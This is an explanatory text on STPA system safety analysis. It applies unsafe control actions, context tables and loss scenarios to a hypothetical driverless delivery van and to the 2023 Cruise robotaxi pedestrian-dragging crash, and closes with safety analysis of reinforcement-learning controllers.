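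The third type concerns when a command starts and the fourth concerns when it ends, so the fourth applies only to commands that have a duration. The van's "pull over" command lasts from the moment the van begins to move aside until it has stopped at the roadside. The remote operator's order to stop is a single message with no duration, so if the van might set off again too early, analysts have to examine the command that releases it.

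Designers can often treat braking either as one continuous command or as a pair of commands, "start braking" and "stop braking". The same problems turn up either way. For example, braking that ends too soon in the first version becomes a "stop braking" command that comes too early in the second.

Words like "too early" need a reference point. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives the example of a space station's robotic arm that captures a visiting vehicle "too early". It is more useful to say that the arm captures the vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are still on, because engineers can design a way to prevent that.

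### The van's "pull over" command

Analysts invert each UCA to get a controller constraint, which states how the controller must behave to prevent that UCA. They derive system-level constraints from hazards in the same way, but a controller constraint applies to a particular controller and command.

Every row in the table below has the driving computer as its source and "pull over" as its control action. T stands for a time the designers have not yet set.

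| UCA | Type | Context | Hazards | Constraint on the driving computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Not provided | The van is in a traffic lane and its sensors cannot reliably detect what is around it | H-1, H-2 | C-1: Must pull over when the van is in a traffic lane and its sensors are unreliable |
| UCA-2 | Not provided | The van is in a traffic lane and a fault will soon stop it | H-2 | C-2: Must pull over before the fault stops the van |
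| UCA-3 | Not provided | The operator has ordered a stop where traffic may be unable to avoid a stationary van | H-2 | C-3: Must pull over, and not stop on the spot, when the operator orders a stop in such a place |
| UCA-4 | Provided | A person is beneath the van | H-1 | C-4: Must not pull over while a person is beneath the van |
| UCA-5 | Provided | A person, vehicle or object is in the space the van would move into | H-1 | C-5: Must not pull over into an occupied space |
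| UCA-6 | Provided, wrong amount | The manoeuvre needs more grip than the road surface offers | H-3 | C-6: Must keep braking and steering within the available grip |
| UCA-7 | Provided, wrong amount | The van moves aside too little and still blocks part of a lane where traffic may be unable to avoid it | H-2 | C-7: Must move the van far enough aside to clear the lane |
| UCA-8 | Provided, wrong direction | The chosen side lies across oncoming traffic | H-1 | C-8: Must not pull over across oncoming traffic |
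| UCA-9 | Too early | The van has not yet cleared a level crossing | H-2 | C-9: Must clear the crossing before pulling over |
| UCA-10 | Too late | More than T seconds have passed since the sensors became unreliable | H-1 | C-10: Must begin to pull over within T seconds |
| UCA-11 | Wrong order | "Brake" has not yet slowed the van enough to turn on that surface | H-3 | C-11: Must slow the van sufficiently before steering aside |
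| UCA-12 | Stopped too soon | Part of the van is still in a lane where traffic may be unable to avoid it | H-2 | C-12: Must continue until the whole van has left the lane |
| UCA-13 | Applied too long | The van has reached the edge of the road and people are on the pavement | H-1 | C-13: Must end the manoeuvre at the edge of the road |

UCA-4 needs a note because a van with a person beneath it has already violated the minimum distance. Moving the van would make that hazard worse and could crush the person. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording such reasoning whenever the link between a UCA and its hazard is not obvious.

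C-4 also illustrates the difference between a true condition and a controller's belief about it. To obey C-4, the computer would need information about whether anyone is beneath the van. According to Thomas, a controller's process model must contain at least the variables that appear in its hazardous contexts, so analysts can compare the two sets of variables. For pulling over, the van's computer has a map, its position and a view to the side and rear, none of which covers the ground beneath the van.

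The designers could add a sensor there, but any sensor can get dirty or break, so they still have to decide what the computer should do when it cannot determine whether a person is beneath the van. The careful choice is to strengthen C-4 so that the computer must not pull over while a person *may* be beneath the van. The UCA still refers to a person actually being there, but the constraint now also covers uncertain cases.

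### Testing every combination of conditions

C-1 and the stronger C-4 can conflict. Suppose a pedestrian falls in front of the van, and the impact knocks out the front camera as the van brakes to a halt. C-1 requires the computer to pull over because the sensors are unreliable, but C-4 forbids this because a person may be beneath the van.

Someone reading down a list of 13 constraints might notice this or might not. Thomas developed a more systematic procedure, because until then analysts had looked for UCAs with little guidance beyond the four types. It works like this:

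1. Choose a controller and one of its commands.
2. List the variables that affect whether the command is safe, starting from the hazards.
3. List the values that each variable can take.
4. Combine the values in every possible way. Each combination is a context.
5. For each context, decide whether giving the command leads to a hazard, including giving it too early or too late.
6. For each context, decide whether withholding the command leads to a hazard.

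Analysts derive variables from a hazard by breaking down the condition it describes. In one of Thomas's examples, a machine treats tumours with a proton beam, and the hazard is irradiating the wrong part of the patient. This gives two variables, the area that the beam is about to hit and the areas it must not hit. The first depends on the beam's target and the patient's position, which depends on the position of the table and how the patient lies on it. Analysts can stop at whichever level of detail suits the decisions they have to make.

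Suppose the van has stopped just past a bend, where traffic may be unable to avoid it. Four yes-or-no variables affect whether it should pull over: whether a person is beneath it, whether the roadside space is free, whether the sensors are reliable, and whether the motor works normally. Together they make 16 contexts, which fit into five rows. The van can drive on only if the sensors are reliable and the motor works normally.

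| Person beneath the van | Roadside space | Can the van drive on? | Contexts covered | Hazard if it pulls over | Hazard if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 8 | H-1 | H-2 |
| No | Occupied | Yes | 1 | H-1 | None |
| No | Occupied | No | 3 | H-1 | H-2 |
| No | Free | Yes | 1 | None | None |
| No | Free | No | 3 | None | H-2 |

In the first and third rows, which cover 11 of the 16 contexts, both pulling over and staying put lead to a hazard.

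A computer can run the same check. For a given command, let P(x) mean that giving it in context x leads to a hazard, and N(x) that withholding it does. Let R(x) mean that the design requires the command in that context. A safe design must satisfy two rules:

- P(x) ⇒ not R(x): if giving the command is hazardous, the design must not require it.
- N(x) ⇒ R(x): if withholding the command is hazardous, the design must require it.

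If P(x) and N(x) are both true for some context, no choice of R satisfies both rules, and the program can flag that context for the engineers. Thomas extends the check to the system's ordinary purposes, so it also finds contexts where the system needs a command to do its job but the command is hazardous.

Thomas tested the procedure mainly on a valve in a nuclear power plant. The valve sits on the pipe that carries steam away from a steam generator, and closing it contains a leak. But closing it also removes one of the ways the reactor loses heat, so other systems have to take over the cooling. Thomas defined 16 contexts using four variables: whether a tube in the generator had ruptured, whether the pipe that brings in water was leaking, whether the steam pipe was leaking, and whether the other cooling systems were adequate. In seven of these contexts, those with a rupture or leak and inadequate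 cooling, both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous.

Thomas consulted nuclear engineers and regulators, and found that earlier safety analyses of the valve might not have covered these seven contexts. For the study, they agreed to keep the valve open if the tube rupture was the only leak, and to close it in the other six contexts. Existing controllers, however, did not account for the other cooling systems and might close the valve after any rupture. Thomas stresses that experts would need to review these choices. The case is good evidence that the procedure can uncover a question that specialists had overlooked, but it does not establish that the study's answer was right.

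### Settling the van's conflict

If a team has ranked its hazards, a program can settle some conflicts by choosing the action with the less serious hazard. This does not help the van's designers, because the van's hazards all link to the same losses. Thomas also warns that designing a system to cause a hazard intentionally is generally unacceptable, and says the best solutions usually change the design.

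SC-4, the constraint for a van that has stopped in a dangerous place, suggests such a change: the van can stay where it is, as long as something warns the traffic. The designers rewrite the constraints:

- C-1: The driving computer must pull over when the van is in a traffic lane and its sensors are unreliable, unless a person may be beneath the van.
- C-4: The driving computer must not move the van while a person may be beneath it.
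- C-14: When C-4 keeps the van in a traffic lane, the driving computer must switch on the warning lights and alert the operator.

C-2 and C-3 need the same exception as C-1. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of what should happen after an automated vehicle has brought itself to a stop, supports a similar rule that the vehicle should stay in its lane if moving would increase the risk. The study adds that remote operators need technical support to recognise the vehicle's failure within a reasonable time. The alert in C-14 should therefore include the reason the van has stopped, because the operator might otherwise try to clear the road by having it moved.

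The word "may" still needs a testable definition, because the van's computer can never entirely rule out a person beneath the van and would never move it if certainty were required. The designers might specify that a person may be beneath the van if it has registered a contact, or if someone came close and the sensors did not detect them leaving. The contact sensor should work independently of the cameras, because the rule matters most when the cameras have failed. After either event, the van would stay still until someone had looked underneath.

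The third row of the context table has a simpler solution. If the roadside space is occupied and the van cannot drive on, it can warn traffic and wait for the space to clear.

On a level crossing, however, warning lights will not stop a train. If a person is beneath the van, no command from the driving computer is safe, so the designers have to make the situation less likely. They could forbid the van to enter a crossing until there is room for it on the far side, or plan routes that avoid crossings. *Automated vehicles* proposes more broadly that a vehicle should not drive in an area where an emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable state, even if it is able to drive there.

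### How quickly the tables grow

A command that depends on n yes-or-no variables has 2^n contexts, so each new variable doubles the number. Analysts have to judge each context twice, once for giving the command and once for withholding it.

| Yes-or-no variables | Contexts | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

At one minute per judgement, analysing ten variables would take about 34 hours for a single command. Asking separately about giving the command too early and too late would double that time.

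Variables with more than two values make the table grow faster. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation about a train door controller, gives each of its five variables the extra value "unknown", which raises the number of combinations from 48 to 324. A door always has an actual position, and "unknown" describes only what the controller believes about it, so analysts can leave that value out when they look for UCAs and add it back when they specify how the controller should act.

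Analysts can shrink the tables in several ways, two of which the van's table uses. Grouping combines variables that call for the same response. For example, unreliable sensors and a faulty motor both become "the van cannot drive on". Thomas similarly groups fire, smoke and toxic gas on a train as an emergency if the passengers have to get out. Leaving out irrelevant values saves even more. Once a person is beneath the van, nothing else affects whether pulling over is hazardous, so one row replaces eight. Thomas's 2012 report for Sandia National Laboratories, an earlier version of the 2013 work with the same title, covers 16 train-door contexts in five rows the same way.

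A grouping can also hide a difference that matters. A van with a faulty motor can still sense its surroundings, whereas a van with unreliable sensors might have to move slowly to the roadside. If the designers want different behaviour in the two cases, they have to split the group again. Ranges of values carry a similar risk. For example, listing only "open" and "closed" for a door omits the case where it is partly open.

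For larger tables, analysts can write rules and let a program fill in the rows. In the nuclear example, one rule, that closing the valve without adequate cooling risks overheating the reactor, fills in eight rows. The program can then report contexts that no rule covers and rules that contradict each other. Thomas describes tables with hundreds of rows that analysts produced from a few rules. This reduces routine work, but analysts still have to know the system well enough to write the rules correctly.

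### What "provably complete" covers

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of UCA are "provably complete", meaning that no other type exists. They do not give a proof alongside the claim, but it is possible to construct one.

Divide time into small steps. Let c mean that the van needs to pull over, and a mean that the computer is giving the command. The computer behaves correctly if it follows two rules at every step:

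- c ⇒ a: if the van needs to pull over, the computer gives the command.
- not c ⇒ not a: if the van does not need to pull over, the computer does not give the command.

A command that comes too late breaks the first rule at the start of the period when the van needs the command, and one that stops too soon breaks the same rule later in that period. A command that comes too early or lasts too long breaks the second rule. At any step the computer either gives the command or does not, so no other kind of error is possible. The argument also covers wrong amounts and directions if analysts treat "pull over gently" and "pull over hard" as different commands.

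The proof shows that two types would be enough, and Thomas uses only "provided" and "not provided" in the formal version of the method. He keeps timing as a separate question because analysts find more problems when they have to think about it explicitly. The history of the list supports him, because it shows that analysts can miss cases that a logically complete list covers. According to Thomas, early uses of STPA did not include commands that last too long. That case was added to the list in 2011, after his procedure had turned up hazardous commands that analysts had missed.

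People can also disagree about what the types mean. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, translate each type into a logical rule that a computer can check against a model of the software. They found that the rule for "not provided" could require the controller to give the command either at every step while the context lasts or at least once. The first reading already excludes commands that come too late or stop too soon, so they chose the second to keep the types separate. A van's controller could satisfy this second rule by giving the command to pull over and cancelling it a moment later, so the rule for stopping too soon has to exclude that case.

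They also found faults in other researchers' published rules. One, meant to catch late commands, rejected a controller that gave the command immediately and kept giving it. Their own rule for lateness requires the command at the first step, so it would need changing to allow the van its T seconds.

The claim of completeness is therefore sound, but it covers only the types of error for each listed command and doesn't imply that the analysts have listed every command. The van's control structure shows how easily they can miss some. It includes "brake", "pull over" and the operator's order to stop, but no command to move off, even though moving off with a person beneath the van would be as dangerous as pulling over. It also has no command for the warning lights that C-14 requires, and none for releasing the van after a stop order. The analysts have to add all three and check each one against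 the four types.

The claim does not cover contexts either. Combining the variables' values gives every context those variables can describe, but Thomas acknowledges that the method still relies on people to identify the right variables and values. If nobody had thought of a person beneath the van, the other three variables would have produced a table of eight contexts. Analysts could have filled in every row and still missed the most dangerous situation.

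The list of hazards also limits which commands count as unsafe, because a command must lead to a listed hazard to be a UCA. In Thomas's train example, keeping the doors closed at an ordinary stop is not a UCA, since inconvenience to passengers is not among the hazards. The van's owners made a similar choice when they left out late deliveries. If they had also forgotten about level crossings and other places where a stationary van is in danger, UCA-2, UCA-3 and UCA-9 would not have linked to any hazard on the list.

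Claims about test coverage have the same limits. Arab and colleagues ran 1,880 simulations of their swerving car and report that their framework covered 100% of unsafe control actions (UCAs). That percentage counts only the UCAs they had derived themselves, one for each of the four types, so it cannot be used to check whether they missed any.

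## Loss scenarios: how the causes are found

In the fourth step of an STPA, analysts work out why a controller might issue an unsafe control action (UCA) and why a safe decision might still lead to a hazard. They write their answers as loss scenarios, which describe the causes, called causal factors.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list factors on their own, such as "loss of power" or "wheel speed sensor failure". Analysts who do this tend to overlook factors that are harmful only in combination, and they end up repeating an FMEA. A scenario connects the factors. In one of the Handbook's examples, an aircraft has just landed, but its automatic brake does not engage because the brake's process model wrongly shows the aircraft as stopped. The wheel speed signal had briefly dropped to zero, which can happen while the anti-skid system is working, so this scenario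 can occur without any component failing.

For the fourth step, analysts add sensors and actuators to the control structure. Actuators, such as brake valves, carry out commands.

### Why the van might pull over with a person beneath it

UCA-4 from the previous step reads: "The driving computer provides 'pull over' while a person is beneath the van." Suppose the van has knocked down a pedestrian and stopped in a traffic lane. C-4 forbids the computer to move the van, and the analysts ask why it might do so anyway. The Handbook gives four general reasons: the controller fails, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong.

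In one possible loss scenario for the van (LS-1), the impact interrupts the power and the driving computer restarts, losing its record of the contact. Its start-up value for the space beneath the van is "clear". The Handbook describes a similar weakness in TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. TCAS starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, but pilots can restart it in the air.

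An algorithm may be flawed because programmers implemented it wrongly, because its specification was wrong, or because circumstances have changed since it was written. In LS-2, the specification lets the contact record expire after two minutes, on the assumption that anyone the van knocks down will have moved away by then, but a badly injured person may be unable to move.

LS-3 starts when the remote operator sees the collision on video and orders a stop, intending the van to stay where it is. But traffic may be unable to avoid the van there, so under C-3 the computer pulls over unless it has registered that a person may be beneath the van. Because the stop command can mean either staying in place or pulling over, the analysts must go back and split it into two commands.

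A process model can be wrong in four ways:

- The controller receives false information. In LS-4, the collision tears the contact sensor's cable, and the computer reads the dead line as "no contact".
- The controller receives correct information but misreads or ignores it. In LS-5, the sensor reports a contact, but the cameras show an empty road ahead, so the software concludes that the pedestrian has walked away.
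- The information arrives late or not at all. In LS-6, a filter that screens out potholes delays the contact signal by 0.3 seconds, and the van has already begun to pull over when the signal arrives.
- The design does not include the information. In LS-7, a child crawls under the parked van from behind to fetch a ball. There is no contact to register, and no sensor covers the child's approach or the space beneath the van.

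When analysts find inadequate feedback, they have to explain its cause. The Handbook gives "touchdown indication is not received" as an example of an unfinished scenario, then completes it with several possible reasons, including wheels that skim over a wet runway and a filter that delays the wheel speed signal. Designers need these reasons because a wet runway and a slow filter require different remedies. If the analysis covers security, analysts also ask how an attacker could make the signal false, late or missing.

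### Why a safe decision might not keep the van still

The analysts now assume that the computer behaves correctly and gives no command to pull over. The van could still move because of a problem in the control path, which carries commands to the wheels, or in the van itself.

In LS-8, the computer orders the van to pull over just before the collision. The emergency stop takes priority, but the motor controller stores the earlier command and carries it out once the van has stopped. Leveson and Thomas describe a death with a similar cause. People in an aircraft's cockpit ordered the bomb bay door to close while a mechanical interlock was holding it open. The command remained pending for several hours, and when a maintenance worker released the interlock, the door closed and killed him.

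LS-9 needs no command at all. The van has stopped on a hill, its brake pressure slowly leaks away, and it rolls.

Each scenario leads to a constraint that engineers can test. The figures here are invented, like the van.

| Scenario | Constraint | Test | Change to the control structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS-1: Restart | C-15: After a restart, the computer must treat the space beneath the van as possibly occupied | Cut the power at different moments after a contact | None |
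| LS-2: Record expires | C-16: A contact record must last until someone has looked beneath the van and released it | Leave a dummy beneath the van for 24 hours | Add a "release" command and a report from the person who looked |
| LS-3: Ambiguous order | C-17: After a "hold" order, the van must stay where it is | Send the order in every operating mode, including halfway through pulling over | Split the stop order into "hold" and "stop at a safe place" |
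| LS-4: Torn cable | C-18: The computer must treat a lost contact signal as a contact | Cut the cable | Add a regular signal that shows the sensor is working |
| LS-5: Contact dismissed | C-19: The computer must not cancel a contact report because of other sensor readings | Trigger the sensor with an empty road in view | None |
| LS-6: Late signal | C-20: After an emergency stop, the van must stay still for at least 1 second | Hit a dummy at several speeds and time the first movement | None |
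| LS-7: No information | C-21: Before leaving a standstill, the computer must check that the space beneath the van is clear | Put a child-sized dummy in different positions beneath the van | Add a sensor for the space beneath |
| LS-8: Stored command | C-22: The motor and steering must reject movement commands more than 0.1 seconds old | Delay and reorder messages | None |
| LS-9: Brake leak | C-23: The brakes must hold a full van without power on the steepest street it uses | Park it there for 24 hours with the power off | None |

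"The contact sensor must be reliable" would not belong in this table, because no test could show that the van had violated it.

Four of the nine scenarios change the control structure, and each change needs its own analysis. For example, the operator might now give the "release" command while a person is still beneath the van. Most causes of that UCA would involve people. The operator may have received a report about a different van, or may have assumed that an earlier "hold" order had taken effect when in fact it never arrived. Leveson and Thomas observe that people who give a command are likely to assume that the system has carried it out. They recommend involving human factors specialists, since a person's understanding of a situation can be wrong in many more ways than a program's stored values.

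### Thomas's formal scenarios

Two teams analysing the same UCA could easily write different scenarios, and a reviewer would struggle to tell what either had missed. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds to a complaint that the format for UCAs works well but the search for scenarios "feels ad-hoc". He sorts scenarios into four classes, with fixed wording for each type of UCA. Here is the wording for two of the van's UCAs, one where the computer gives a command and one where it fails to give one.

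| Class | UCA-4: gives "pull over" with a person beneath the van | UCA-1: does not give "pull over" when its sensors are unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | The computer gives the command, although an input correctly indicates a person beneath the van | The computer does not give the command, although an input correctly indicates unreliable sensors |
| 2. Unsafe feedback | A person is beneath the van, but the inputs do not adequately indicate this | The sensors are unreliable, but the inputs do not adequately indicate this |
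| 3. Unsafe control path | The computer does not give the command, but the motor and steering receive it | The computer gives the command, but the motor and steering do not receive it |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | The motor and steering do not receive the command, but the van moves anyway | The motor and steering receive the command, but the van does not move aside |

The four classes cover every scenario for UCA-4. If the computer gave the command, the inputs either indicated the person (class 1) or did not (class 2). If the computer did not give the command, the motor and steering either received it anyway (class 3) or did not (class 4). Some scenarios fit two classes, because one input may be right while another is wrong.

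The proof covers only the classes, so analysts still have to think of the causes within each. But the classes make some gaps easy to see. A team working on UCA-1 might spend all its time on why the computer would not detect a sensor fault, which is class 2. On seeing that class 1 was empty, the team would ask why the computer might detect the fault but keep driving.

Thomas's method also changes the order of work. Analysts first write broad scenarios and look for solutions, then refine the scenarios with more design detail and look again. In a shorter tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) calls for refinement only if the team has not found a solution. The van's existing rule that someone must look underneath after any contact is a solution to a broad scenario, because it does not depend on a list of every way a camera can miss a person.

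Analysts can refine a scenario by asking the system's engineers. In a real project, this took under 15 minutes for one class of scenario. For more rigour, they can examine the parts of a general controller model, including its responsibilities, algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs and current mode. Thomas's refinement of class 1 stops at the controller's boundary. If the cause is a bad input, the analysts trace its source under class 2.

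Thomas has a useful technique for finding causes that involve no failure. Analysts assume that the sensor works exactly as specified and ask what could make it produce the misleading output. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors reported a touchdown when vibration exceeded some level X. The vague question "why might the feedback be wrong?" then becomes "how could vibration exceed X while the lander is in the air?", which an engineer who knew the landing legs could answer.

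The same technique works on the van's contact sensor. Suppose the sensor reports a contact when the force on the bumper exceeds a set level. The analysts would ask how a person could get beneath the van without pressing that hard on the bumper. The child with the ball could, and so could a pedestrian whom another vehicle has knocked over and pushed under the van from the side.

Thomas lists 14 applications of the method between 2016 and 2024, in fields including aircraft, nuclear power, cars and software. He reports that in every one, analysts found critical scenarios or causes that people had overlooked. These included catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems, found after certification but just before operation, and software flaws that would have caused large outages about a week later. He also says the method takes longer to teach, but it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform.

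These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because Thomas gives no counts and took part in several of the applications. "Previously overlooked" often means that an ordinary safety assessment had missed the problem, and the older form of STPA might have found it too. In a better test, separate teams would apply the old and new versions of the fourth step to the same UCAs.

### The Cruise collision

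On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco did almost exactly what UCA-4 describes. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors. The fullest account is in Cruise's (2024) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a report that the company commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

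A pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. In Exponent's timeline, zero is the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends braking and steering commands |
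| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her beneath it |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation causes the software to begin another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 6 metres further on |

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in both reports and adds that remote staff connected to the car when it was already pulling over. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. In its order, which Quinn Emanuel quotes, the department wrote that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

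This evidence has limits. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version omits much of the detail about the software. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. According to Fortune (2024), the investigators could not establish exactly what the remote staff saw.

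Exponent also seems to contradict itself about the first impact. Its summary suggests that the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which came 2.9 seconds earlier. But in the body of the analysis, Exponent calculates that a braking command as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. Its account of the pull-over, the part relevant here, is clearer.

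### The collision in the control loop

The facts that Exponent and Koopman report fit the control loop well, although neither used STAMP. The control action was "pull over", and the context that made it unsafe was a person beneath the car.

The control algorithm selected a response based on where the impact had occurred. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software registered a side impact, so it selected a milder response, stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software's map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the car moved to find a place to stop. The process model therefore contained two errors, one about the pedestrian's position and one about the car's.

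The error about the pedestrian came from poor feedback about her location. The software located an impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. By then, only her raised leg was in view of the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Exponent, recognising her as a pedestrian would not have helped, because the software responded the same way to a collision with any object that was not a vehicle.

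Once the car was moving, the software had more feedback but did not use it to find her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body also resisted the car's movement, and a wheel spun. The software treated the resulting mismatch in wheel rotation as a problem with the car, which finally made it stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

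Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so an FMEA of the car's parts might have found nothing wrong. However, someone could have listed "wrong impact location" as a failure of the collision software.

In Thomas's scheme, the pull-over could belong to class 1 or class 2, depending on whether the analysts treat the software that interprets camera images as part of the controller or part of the sensors. If it is part of the controller, the controller received a correct image of the pedestrian's legs and misinterpreted it, which is class 1. If it is part of the sensors, the controller received inadequate feedback, which is class 2. Two teams could therefore classify the same scenario differently without either being wrong.

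A constraint for this scenario would forbid the car from moving after hitting a person until someone had confirmed that moving was safe. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least a remote override before moving again. His later article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. The constraint would change the control structure, because remote staff would need a command to release the car and enough feedback to use it safely. The car initially sent them a three-second video that showed only the collision. If they had approved a move based on that clip, the outcome might have been the same.

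### The problem of hindsight

The right constraint is easy to write once the accident is known. The van's UCA-4 is not evidence of whether analysts would have found the Cruise scenario in advance, because anyone inventing such an example today can know about the crash. Thomas acknowledges that solutions can look obvious once the analyst has a scenario. He considers this an advantage of writing scenarios, but it also makes past accidents a poor test of the method.

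A fair test would be to give analysts Cruise's design documents from before October 2023 and see whether they list the scenario. It would also mean counting the other scenarios they list, because engineers could easily overlook one warning among a thousand.

The full sequence would have been very hard to predict because it required a second vehicle, a pedestrian hidden from the lidar and an error in the map. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such an impact. But analysts could have found the hazard without predicting the sequence, by asking what would happen if the car pulled over with a person beneath it and then noticing that it had no dependable way to detect one. This is a good argument for starting from the unsafe command rather than from chains of events, though it does not show that a real team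 would have asked the question.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is STAMP's method for investigating accidents. An investigator using CAST would also ask why the map was wrong and why the company let the car move again without human approval. The published reports contain little on either question because Exponent excluded Cruise's wider safety systems and culture from its work.

### What "causal" means in STPA

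STPA is a structured search for possible causes. A loss scenario describes conditions that could lead to a hazard. Analysts do not estimate how often those conditions occur or how much safer the system would be without one of them.

Structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, are designed to answer questions of the second kind. Each variable in the model has an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes. To find the effect of a change, the analyst replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates the rest.

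The Cruise pull-over makes a small example. Let S be 1 if the software registers a side impact, and let E be 1 if it judges the car's present position unacceptable. Let M be 1 if the car moves again. On Exponent's description of the logic:

M = S × E

In the crash, both S and E were 1, so the car moved. Setting either to 0 makes M 0, so correcting either error would have kept the car still. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Both have the same role in the equation, so the labels reflect a judgement about which error mattered more.

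With probabilities, such a model can also compare remedies. Suppose a person is beneath the van after a collision, and the computer checks for them with both a contact sensor, which misses them 4% of the time, and a camera, which misses them 10% of the time. If the two checks are independent, both miss the person in 0.4% of cases. But if one processor reads both signals, and in 2% of collisions it freezes and keeps reporting "clear", the chance of missing the person rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.004, or about 2.4%.

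The designers could add a third sensor that misses the person only 5% of the time. If the same processor reads it, the chance falls to about 2.0%. If they instead give the contact sensor its own processor, the chance falls to about 0.5%. An STPA could suggest both remedies but would not show that the second is much better.

The two approaches can be combined, with STPA supplying the variables and the links between them, and tests or simulations supplying the numbers. A control loop is circular, because commands change the process and the process changes the feedback. Most structural causal models do not allow cycles, so the analyst has to split the loop into time steps, where the current feedback affects the next command and that command affects the feedback after it. The numbers can also give a false sense of precision. If nobody has thought of the frozen processor, the model will still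 produce 0.4%, with no sign that anything is missing.

### Why the search has no natural end

Each answer to "why?" can prompt another "why?" For example, the contact sensor gave no signal because its cable had come loose. The cable came loose because a mechanic had not tightened it, and the mechanic had not tightened it because the manual omitted that step. An analyst could go on to examine the manual's publisher and the deadline it was working to. STAMP defines control broadly enough that all of these count as causal factors.

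The available lists of causes also lack a clear stopping point. Leveson and Thomas describe their detailed guidance on scenarios as "almost surely incomplete" and warn against using it as a checklist. Analysts can use Thomas's four classes to decide where to look, but not how many causes to find in each class.

A practical rule is to stop tracing causes once a constraint would prevent the hazard whatever the deeper cause. Under C-18, the van treats a lost contact signal as a contact, so it will stay still whether a mechanic, a rodent or the collision itself disconnected the cable. The analysts don't need to trace the fault back to the maintenance manual. The rule works less well when the safe response is disruptive. If loose cables left vans stranded in traffic every week, the company would want to know why the cables were coming loose.

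The rule also depends on the constraint working, and each new safeguard can go wrong in its own ways. For example, the regular signal that shows the contact sensor is working could continue after the sensor has stopped responding. Even before refinement, Thomas's four classes produce 52 broad scenarios from the van's 13 UCAs for "pull over" alone.

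## Learned controllers and AI agents

So far, the van's driving computer has been an ordinary program, with stored values and rules that an engineer can read. Its designers could replace the part that plans manoeuvres with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted by training. The losses, hazards and unsafe control actions (UCAs) would stay the same, because pulling over with a person beneath the van is just as dangerous whichever kind of program commands it.

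The difficulty comes in the fourth step, when analysts ask why the computer might give that command. An engineer could find the start-up value in LS-1 and the expiry rule in LS-2 by reading the program. A trained network may have no single stored value for the space beneath the van and no separate rule about when to pull over, so analysts cannot examine its process model and control algorithm separately. They can still look for bad sensor data, lost commands and leaking brakes, but they have little to inspect in the first of Thomas's four classes, where the controller receives correct information and still does the wrong thing.

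Retraining may also invalidate earlier test results. Retraining a network to handle icy bends may alter weights that also affect how it behaves around cyclists, whereas a reviewer can see what changed when a programmer corrects one rule.

### RL-STPA

One response is to replace inspection with experiments. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, do this for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training searches for a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that maximises the expected value of

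r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With the γ of 0.99 used in their experiment, a penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Standard training accounts for safety only through the reward, so it will not discourage a danger that the designers left out of it.

The team tried the method on a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It reinterprets STPA as follows:

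1. **Purpose.** Analysts define losses, hazards and constraints as usual. For example, the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.
2. **Control structure.** Analysts divide the mission into phases, because they cannot divide the network into parts. The drone's phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The network learns the whole mission at once, but analysts test each phase separately.
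3. **UCAs.** Analysts apply the four types to a whole behaviour, such as "obstacle avoidance", since the network may have no individual command with that meaning. In one UCA, the drone does not steer away strongly enough to keep its distance.
4. **Loss scenarios.** Analysts run the policy repeatedly under different conditions, such as wind, fog, sensor noise and slow motors, and look for conditions that go with failures.
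5. **Requirements.** Analysts set limits on the conditions in which the drone may fly, and propose changes to the reward or the training. The engineers retrain the network and return to the second step.

The published results concern obstacle avoidance, after 20 million steps of training.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
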